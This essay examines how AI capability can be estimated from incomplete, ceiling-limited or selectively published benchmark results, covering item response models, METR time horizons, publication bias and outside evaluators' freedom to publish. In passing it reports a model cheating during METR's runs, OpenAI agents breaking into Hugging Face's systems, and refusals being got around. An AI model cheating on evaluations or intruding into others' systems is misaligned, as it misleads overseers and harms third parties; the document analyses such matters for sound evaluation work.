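These calculations assume the difficulties are known, and an error in a difficulty moves the bound by the same amount. If the harder test's difficulty is actually 3.5, the upper bound should be 2.11. Overestimating the difficulty of new benchmarks therefore makes a failure on them seem weaker evidence of low capability than it is, and a pass seem stronger evidence of high capability than it is.

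Reports can also contradict each other. If the two tests had difficulties of 1 and 3, the same result on the first test would require a capability of at least 2.39, and the same result on the second would require at most 1.61. Measurement error or a wrong difficulty or slope could explain the conflict. The model might also be much better at the skills that the first test measures than at those the second measures.

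Many tests of dangerous capabilities can't be used in this way. If a developer ran a private test only on its own models and published only pass/fail verdicts, the verdicts may help to rank those models. But they are consistent with almost any level of capability, because the test's difficulty is unknown. To place the test on the common scale, an analyst needs results on it, preferably exact scores, from models whose capability is known from other tests.

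### When the empty cells are not random

Fitting the curve to the 1,324 scores alone gives each of the 5,478 empty cells a likelihood factor of 1, so those cells don't affect the estimate. This is correct only if the missing scores are ignorable in Rubin's sense. A score withheld because it was bad is not ignorable, and treating it as if it were biases the estimate.

Suppose a developer publishes results for individual tasks but deletes a random half of its model's failures. A model that solved 50 of 100 tasks now has 50 successes and 25 failures, so its odds of success have doubled from 1:1 to 2:1. The odds double at every level of difficulty, which raises the estimated ability by ln 2, or about 0.69 units, in an item response model with a discrimination of 1.

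If all developers delete half of their failures, however, the fit lowers every task's estimated difficulty by 0.69 and leaves the models' relative abilities unchanged. The ranking is correct, but the success rates are all too high. A simulation that checks only rankings can therefore miss a large bias in the scores.

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated test results with three kinds of gaps. They generated the answers of 1,000 models to 1,000 tasks from a two-parameter item response model, hid some answers, and repeated each simulation 50 times. They then compared several estimation methods, including their own new method.

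In the first simulation, every answer had the same chance of being missing, up to 80%. Accuracy fell as the share of missing answers rose, and most methods did about equally well.

In the second, which Qu and colleagues call missing at random, the chance of a gap rose with the model's row number and the task's column number in the table. The results were similar. But the simulation drew abilities and difficulties without regard to position in the table, so the gaps, though uneven, were unrelated to ability or difficulty. Real evaluation data poses a harder problem because weak or old models often have fewer results.

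In the third simulation, whether an answer was missing depended on whether it was correct. Qu and colleagues chose some tasks at random and hid every incorrect answer to them, leaving all other answers visible. They report that their method still ranked the models well and recovered the underlying scores accurately, whereas mirt, an older software package based on the EM algorithm, never produced an estimate.

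On the chosen tasks, this amounts to publishing only passes, as when a benchmark records refusals or crashes as missing answers instead of failures. The same rule applied to every model, so the simulation does not represent a developer hiding its own models' failures. Each model also kept its full record on the remaining tasks, which protects the ranking. Qu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the estimated abilities by rank correlation, which would not reveal a shift shared by all models. The simulation therefore gives little reason to trust estimates from selectively published results.

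Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, derive confidence intervals for models' abilities and missing results when a table of results is incomplete. Their theory assumes that each result is observed independently and with the same probability, so it does not cover cases where developers choose which results to release.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting in an appendix to the Rosetta Stone study. They divided benchmarks from 2024 or later into nine on which at least one of eight major developers had reported a result and ten on which none had. They then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each set. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress. The difference was not statistically significant (the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the anchor).

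With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also can't distinguish between two possible causes, since developers may train their models for the benchmarks they report or may publish only good results. Epoch AI ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself, so developers can't withhold those scores. The test compares two sets of benchmarks, so it would not detect a developer that withheld its worst results from both.

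Ho and colleagues also select scores themselves, keeping only the highest when a model has several on the same benchmark from different test settings. This favours models that were tested in more ways.

### How far to trust the estimates

Even without selective publication, methods designed for human exams can be poorly suited to AI data. An exam may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, whereas a benchmark may have thousands of tasks and results for a few dozen models. The models' abilities may also cluster instead of following a bell curve.

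Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters in 18,000 simulated conditions. They took realistic task parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks for language models, generated answers under three item response models, and compared four ways to estimate the parameters:

- *Marginal maximum likelihood* averages over an assumed distribution of abilities while it estimates the tasks' parameters.
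- *Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws many sets of parameters in proportion to how plausible they are.
- *Variational inference* approximates that range of plausible values with a simpler distribution, which is faster.
- The *pseudo-Siamese estimator* is a neural network, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* introduced for language-model benchmarks.

Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and task parameters when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. An analyst with a small set of models and a large benchmark may therefore have no method that is both practical and reliable.

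Qu and colleagues found similar results. They ran mirt on 2,211 models' real answers to six benchmarks. It worked on the two benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 tasks but failed to converge on the four larger ones. In their simulations, a package based on variational inference was substantially less accurate than the other methods.

Their own method handled all six benchmarks and ran at least 41 times faster than the fastest competing method. On five of the benchmarks, it also gave nearly the same ranking from different starting values. On the sixth, a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, the rank correlation between some pairs of settings averaged only 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.36 over 50 runs. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, a few of those runs must have produced very different rankings. Running such a method from several starting points before trusting the result can help reveal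 this instability.

In simulations by Qu and colleagues, adding tasks mainly improved the estimates of the models' abilities, while adding models mainly improved the estimates of the tasks' difficulties. An analyst needs a good estimate of difficulty to convert a pass or a clearance into a bound, so results from more models are more useful here than results from more tasks.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* uses only 12 models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability. After leaving out one model at a time on non-agentic benchmarks, the paper concludes that 12 are enough for stable difficulty estimates. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. If all 12 models fail a task, leaving one out barely changes the estimate, even though the data put no upper limit on the task's difficulty.

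### Developers that are strong in one domain

Rating models with a single capability number means assuming that a model that is better at one test is better at all of them. The Rosetta Stone study found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can recognise where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities.

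They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explain most of the variation in scores. The first is close to general capability. The second, which he calls "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

A *multidimensional item response model* gives each model several abilities. With two, the chance of success is:

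P(success) = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

The weights a₁ and a₂ show how much the task depends on each ability, and d sets its difficulty. The earlier contradiction, in which a model's capability had to be at least 2.39 and at most 1.61, disappears if the first test measures only programming and the second only vision, because the two results are then bounds on different abilities.

The choice between estimating one overall ability and two separate abilities matters most when a developer publishes results only in its best domain. Suppose programming and visual ability each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among all AI models, with a correlation of 0.8. A developer's programming results place its new AI model at 2. A single-ability statistical model would predict that its visual ability is also 2. A two-ability statistical model predicts 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a standard deviation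 of 0.6, so the 95% range is 0.4 to 2.8.

Even 1.6 may be too high, because the correlation describes models in general, and a developer that concentrates on programming may produce models with unusually weak vision. If some of its earlier models have visual test results, the analyst can estimate how far they fall below the general pattern and adjust the prediction. Without such results, the analyst can't tell from the data whether an adjustment is needed.

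Estimating more than one ability for each AI model also requires more data. The single-ability model in the Rosetta Stone study has 253 parameters. A second ability would add 179 capabilities and 38 slopes, leaving fewer than three scores per parameter. Unless the analyst adds constraints, the ability axes are arbitrary, because rotating them changes the estimated abilities but not the predictions.

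Combining test results is more practical with data on individual tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks to estimate how many separate abilities the questions measure. Its method can also predict a model's results on the full set from 1% to 3% of the questions. An outside evaluator with access to a model could therefore run a short test in each domain the developer left out, instead of relying on an assumed correlation.

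## Estimating capability when a model reaches the top of the test

An item response model infers a task's difficulty from how AI models perform on it. METR instead measures difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. It reports each AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models now complete many of METR's longest tasks, so their horizons are becoming right-censored.

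### From task results to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the length of each task. An AI model then attempts every task several times. If t is the length of a task, METR's curve for the model's chance of success is:

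p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the bracketed term is 0.25. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β were 1, it would be 3 hours.

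A model with a horizon of 12 hours usually finishes a 12-hour task much faster than a person, so the horizon is not how long the model works alone. Its chance of success can also vary between 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

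### Too few failures

The table shows how the uncertainty has grown. The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 estimates, and the last from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
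| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The lower limits stay at roughly half the estimate throughout, while the upper limit has moved further from it. Lee explains that METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it has tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available.

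The data then do little to constrain the horizon, as two invented curves show. One has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, and the other has a horizon of 24 hours and a slope of 0.5.

| Task length | Success if the horizon is 12 hours | Success if the horizon is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 83% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 71% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 55% |

METR's suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. If each of those 31 counts as one observation, the success rate on them has a standard error of about 9 points, about the same as the difference between the curves at 16 hours. Adding long tasks helps more than repeating attempts, since a model often succeeds or fails at the same task every time. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

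METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and its longest task is no more than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The 16-hour figure is the point above which METR stops trusting its measurements, not a lower confidence limit. For an analyst who wants to allow for sampling error, the lower bound is 8.5 hours.

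GPT-5.6 Sol's capability is harder still to estimate. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. These figures differ by a factor of more than 20, even though they describe the same behaviour. Without a decision on how to treat cheating as evidence of capability, the cautious entry is "at least 11.3 hours", before any allowance for sampling error.

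It may help to think of a test as a sensor with a limited range. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms is accurate at 80 and useless at 200. A test loses accuracy more gradually, as its score curve flattens towards 100%. For a logistic curve with slope α and a score error of τ:

error in capability ≈ τ / (α × p × (1 − p))

A toy calculation estimates capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index scale from scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The error is about five times larger at 95% because p × (1 − p), where p is the score, falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. This assumes that the error in the score is the same at every level, but real scores tend to vary less near the ceiling. If the only error came from the limited number of problems, the error in the estimate would grow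 by a factor of 2.3. Under either assumption, a score of 100% gives no upper limit on capability.

### Entering "at least 16 hours" in a trend line

Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and calculate the doubling time from its slope. Suppose four models, released in months 0, 4, 8 and 12, have horizons of exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The doubling time is four months. A fifth model then reaches the top of the test, and the evaluator reports its horizon as "at least 16 hours".

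The table shows the doubling time under three treatments of the fifth model, for two possible release dates. The right-censored treatment uses the Tobit likelihood and assumes that horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

| Treatment of "at least 16" | Fifth model released in month 20 | Fifth model released in month 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Entered as exactly 16 | 4.9 months | 3.6 months |
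| Dropped | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Right-censored | 3.9 months | 3.4 months |

The earlier trend predicts 32 hours for month 20. The report of at least 16 hours is consistent with this, so it hardly changes the right-censored estimate, and dropping it does little harm. Entering it as exactly 16 hours creates a slowdown that nobody observed and lowers the forecast for month 32 from 256 hours to about 104.

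In month 14, the trend predicts only 11 hours, so "at least 16" is evidence of faster progress. Dropping the result discards that evidence, and entering it as exactly 16 uses only part of it. Entering the bound as a score also distorts the estimated trend more with each further model that reaches the ceiling. If the next five models all scored "at least 16" and were entered as 16, progress would appear to have stopped.

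### People who did not finish

The same data are also censored in a second way. METR bases the length of a task on the people who completed it, so a person who worked for eight hours and gave up does not count. METR acknowledges that treating such an attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would increase its estimates of task length. It left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

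Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and a third stops after 8 hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the two finishing times is 4 hours. To include the third person, we can assume that the logarithms of people's times are normally distributed around the logarithm of the task's length, with a standard deviation of 0.78, METR's estimate for single attempts. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the task's length, with the third time treated as censored at 8 hours, is then 6.0 hours. Counting the 8 hours as a finishing time would give 5.0 hours, which is too low because the third person would have needed more than 8 hours. If the third person had stopped after only 2 hours, the censored estimate would be 4.5 hours.

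METR's reason for excluding these attempts is only partly convincing. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event, can handle people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as the end of a contract. It gives wrong results if the recorded time does not reflect progress on the task, for example because someone misread the instructions and spent six hours on the wrong problem. Distinguishing these two kinds of failure requires notes on every attempt.

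ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that accounting for failed attempts raises the AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This would be expected if the correction is similar for tasks of all lengths, because multiplying every task length by the same number raises the trend line without changing its slope. The doubling time would change if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That might happen if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

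The long tasks also have the least human data. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. By METR's calculation, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which pushes the horizons of the best models up. Failed attempts push those horizons down, and nobody knows which error is larger.

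METR tried to estimate the effect of this noise by adding more of it, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is rough, and METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

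### How much the curve decides

Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure made all the curves slightly too flat. The procedure subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from each curve's goodness-of-fit score, a common technique called *regularisation*. After a long run of successes, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so strong models' 50% horizons were overestimated. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 80% horizons, by contrast, had generally been too low.

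The logistic curve causes a related problem even when there are no mistakes. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%, so these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

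METR then tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR tested the curves on task families left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same slope for all AI models predicted results best. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

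Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed the advantage of a shared slope, which beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They also related difficulty to the time a task takes humans with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in capability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve improves estimates in the middle of the range, but it cannot make up for the missing failures at the top.

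METR thinks the choice of tasks matters even more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public. Excluding them cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because that removed its high scores on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The scores seem legitimate, and their influence shows how few tasks the estimate depends on.

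### Equal fits and different forecasts

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, fitted a Bayesian item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random component. It compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time, which fit the data about equally well. The table shows when three of them reach 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated programming.

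| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The fourth shape levels off and almost never reaches either. If ability grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, here doubling every 4.3 months. The intervals all leave out the uncertainty about which shape is right and treat the human times as exact.

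A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. After the reanalysis added the older models, the four shapes still fit about equally well.

The two sides also disagreed about 80% horizons. Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean the length at which a model solves a *typical* task 80% of the time, or the length at which it solves 80% of attempts across *all* tasks of that length. The second standard is stricter. For example, if difficulty varies twice as much between tasks as performance does within a task, a model that solves the typical task 80% of the time solves only about 65% of attempts overall. The reanalysis claimed that METR used the easier standard and so overstated current 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

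METR's side replied that its curve pools all tasks of similar length, which brings it closer to the stricter standard. For one recent AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for all tasks. Its author withdrew the claim about METR's method but kept the statistical model. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

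### Raising the ceiling

The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

METR has nevertheless extended its tests, in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that require judgement. One of these asked AI models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Because every model failed, that task puts no lower bound on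 their ability, which is the opposite of the problem with the old suite.

### Reading the transcripts

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes a way to learn more about models from a test that has become too easy. Two models may both solve a task, one directly and the other after many wrong turns, and the transcripts of their attempts record this difference even though the scores don't.

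To test the idea, the study simulated saturation on existing benchmarks. It used the models released in one half-year as references to predict the abilities of those released in the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The prediction methods used only correct solutions to these tasks. The study estimated abilities from the remaining, harder tasks with an item response model and treated those estimates as the true values.

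In the most successful method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts for evidence of greater capability, and these comparisons were converted into estimates using the reference models' known abilities. The baseline used only scores, and since every visible answer was correct, it could only give each new model the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the mean squared errors for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

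| Domain | Scores alone | Comparing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall, the error was 5.3 times smaller, which reduced the typical miss from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The improvement was statistically significant only in programming and cybersecurity. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, did not significantly beat the baseline overall.

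However, the baseline assumes no improvement, so it is easy to beat. New models are usually better than those of the previous half-year, and a forecaster who added the usual improvement would also beat it. The study shows that the transcripts contain information, but a comparison with a trend line would better measure how much they add.

Earlier periods gave worse results. In mathematics and science, comparing transcripts failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten periods. The worst was in early 2025, when capability jumped with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The method underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and hiding the reasoning text removed only about half of the squared error. An evaluator who relied on the method to check these models against a danger threshold could have cleared a model that was above it.

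Another obstacle is that developers of closed models often withhold the reasoning. Removing it from the transcripts more than tripled the error in programming, cybersecurity and science. The study tested the method on six closed models with hidden reasoning, only in programming, and it still beat the baseline for all six.

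## Finding out whether publication depended on the result

The methods described so far work only if the analyst knows why results are missing. AI developers seldom give the reason, so the analyst has to infer it from which results they publish, what outsiders find when they repeat the tests, and what outside evaluators are free to report.

### Where selection can enter

Four decisions affect what the public learns about a score, and each can depend on how good the score is:

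1. *Which tests to run.* A developer may skip a test after a private trial goes badly. It may also try many private variants of a model and enter only the best, as some have done on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena.
2. *Which results to publish.* A developer may run twenty tests and announce five.
3. *Which threshold to name.* A developer that sees a score of 63 can announce "above 60", and one that sees 58 can announce "above 55".
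4. *Whether an outside evaluator may publish.* A contract may require the developer's consent.

The meaning of a published verdict depends on whether the threshold was chosen before or after the score was known. In the running example, if the model passes a threshold fixed in advance at 60, its expected score is 66.4. If the developer instead names the highest multiple of 5 that the model reached, "at least 60" means a score between 60 and 65, and the expected score is 62.3.

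The other three decisions determine whether a result appears at all. Together they make up the *publication rule* π(y), the probability that a result with score y becomes public. The expected average of the published scores is:

μ + Cov(y, π(y)) / E[π(y)]

Here Cov is the covariance between a score and its chance of publication, and E[π(y)] is the expected share of results published. If the covariance is zero, there is no bias, no matter how few results are published.

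### Bias upwards and bias downwards

A developer advertising a model gains from high scores. Suppose that in the running example, developers publish every score above 60 and withhold four out of five scores below it. The published average is then 61.3 instead of 55.

A developer trying to show that a model is not dangerous benefits from low scores. If developers publish every score below 60 and withhold four out of five scores above it, the published average is 51.3. This error is smaller only because fewer models score above 60, so withholding the same share removes fewer results.

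A developer can also get a low score without withholding anything. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* about reports that give results only for models with their safeguards switched on. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will look less dangerous than it would if someone got around the refusals.

Some results stay private because publishing them would be hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues accept this for sensitive details of chemical and biological tests. They recommend that the developer give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. This withholding probably biases the published record downwards, because results from highly capable models are more likely to be hazardous.

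Commercial secrecy does not bias published results in such an obvious direction. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

An analyst should allow for publication rules that differ between kinds of document. A launch announcement is more likely to omit weak results, while a safety report is more likely to omit alarming ones. Combining the two kinds of document will not necessarily cancel the resulting errors, because the errors usually concern different capabilities.

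### Benchmarks in launch announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers named in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

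Selective publication could produce this pattern. Different models do well on different tests, so a developer that picks its best results after seeing them will highlight a different set each time. Baack and colleagues also think the developers probably ran other tests besides the benchmarks they highlighted.

But there are several innocent explanations:

- More than a quarter of the benchmarks first came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them.
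- Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and competitors may have had little reason to use those.
- The releases include models that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests from models that produce text.
- Baack and colleagues left out model cards (the technical documents that accompany many releases) and research papers, so a result missing from an announcement may have appeared elsewhere.

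The omission of model cards also explains why none of the 231 benchmarks tests safety or social bias, since developers usually put those results in model cards.

The main limitation is that the dataset shows which benchmarks developers named, but not how their models would have scored on the others. A developer that chose its five tests in advance could produce the same list as one that ran twenty and reported the five best results.

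A better test would use benchmarks that a developer reported for one model and dropped for the next. An outsider could run them on the newer model and compare its scores with those predicted from its other results. Scores well below the predictions would suggest selective reporting. A developer may also drop a benchmark because its models have reached the ceiling, but then the newer model should score near 100%.

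The comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks by Ho and colleagues, described earlier, comes close to this but was inconclusive.

### Accurate scores can still be selected

It is easier to check whether published scores are correct. Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with its own results. For each of eight developers, it chose the best-performing model that it had tested itself. The table shows both scores in percent, with the standard error of Epoch AI's score.

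| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

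No difference between a reported score and Epoch AI's is larger than its standard error, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had not reported a score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Of the other seven reported scores, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. The data are therefore consistent with a small overstatement but not a large one.

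For a single model, the comparison would often miss a moderate overstatement. If the standard error is 2.7 points, a developer that added 3 points to its score would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would be more sensitive, because both runs used the same questions and much of the standard error probably comes from which questions the benchmark contains. Developers would have to publish their models' individual answers to make this possible.

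Even a perfect match would not show that the unpublished scores were similar. If the developers in the running example publish exact scores only for the 62 models that scored above 60, an auditor who repeats all 62 tests will find no errors, but the published average will be far too high.

Developers are also unlikely to publish GPQA Diamond results selectively. In Baack and colleagues' data, it was the second most popular benchmark overall and the most popular among Western developers. Readers would therefore notice if a developer left it out, but not if the developer left out a benchmark that no one else uses.

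No such comparison is possible for most results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 98.2% of the cases where a model had a result on a benchmark, only one party had reported it. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

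This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's result, but Epoch AI checked eight leading models on one standard test, while Reuel and colleagues compared whatever different organisations had published, often with different test settings. They also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Without those settings, an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or ran the test differently.

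### Whether outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator can fill some of the gaps, but only if the developer cannot block an unfavourable report. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. All 12 scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, including Anthropic's, which had the highest score for the transparency of evaluation results in general (77%). The scores measure only what developers committed to in their frameworks, so they are not evidence that any developer had suppressed a report.

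In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the discussions, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5.

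Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

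The first agreements followed within weeks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI redact confidential evidence but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If an evaluator can report that material is missing, readers at least know about the gap.

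These terms protect only what the evaluators get to see, and a developer that limits what they can examine may have little need to edit their reports. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read the company's internal messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

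Evaluators may also hold back without a contractual ban. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. They told Reuters that they had changed the report's emphasis and tone because of OpenAI's feedback but, apart from redacting nonpublic information, had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

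*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter terms, under which evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. Developers could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

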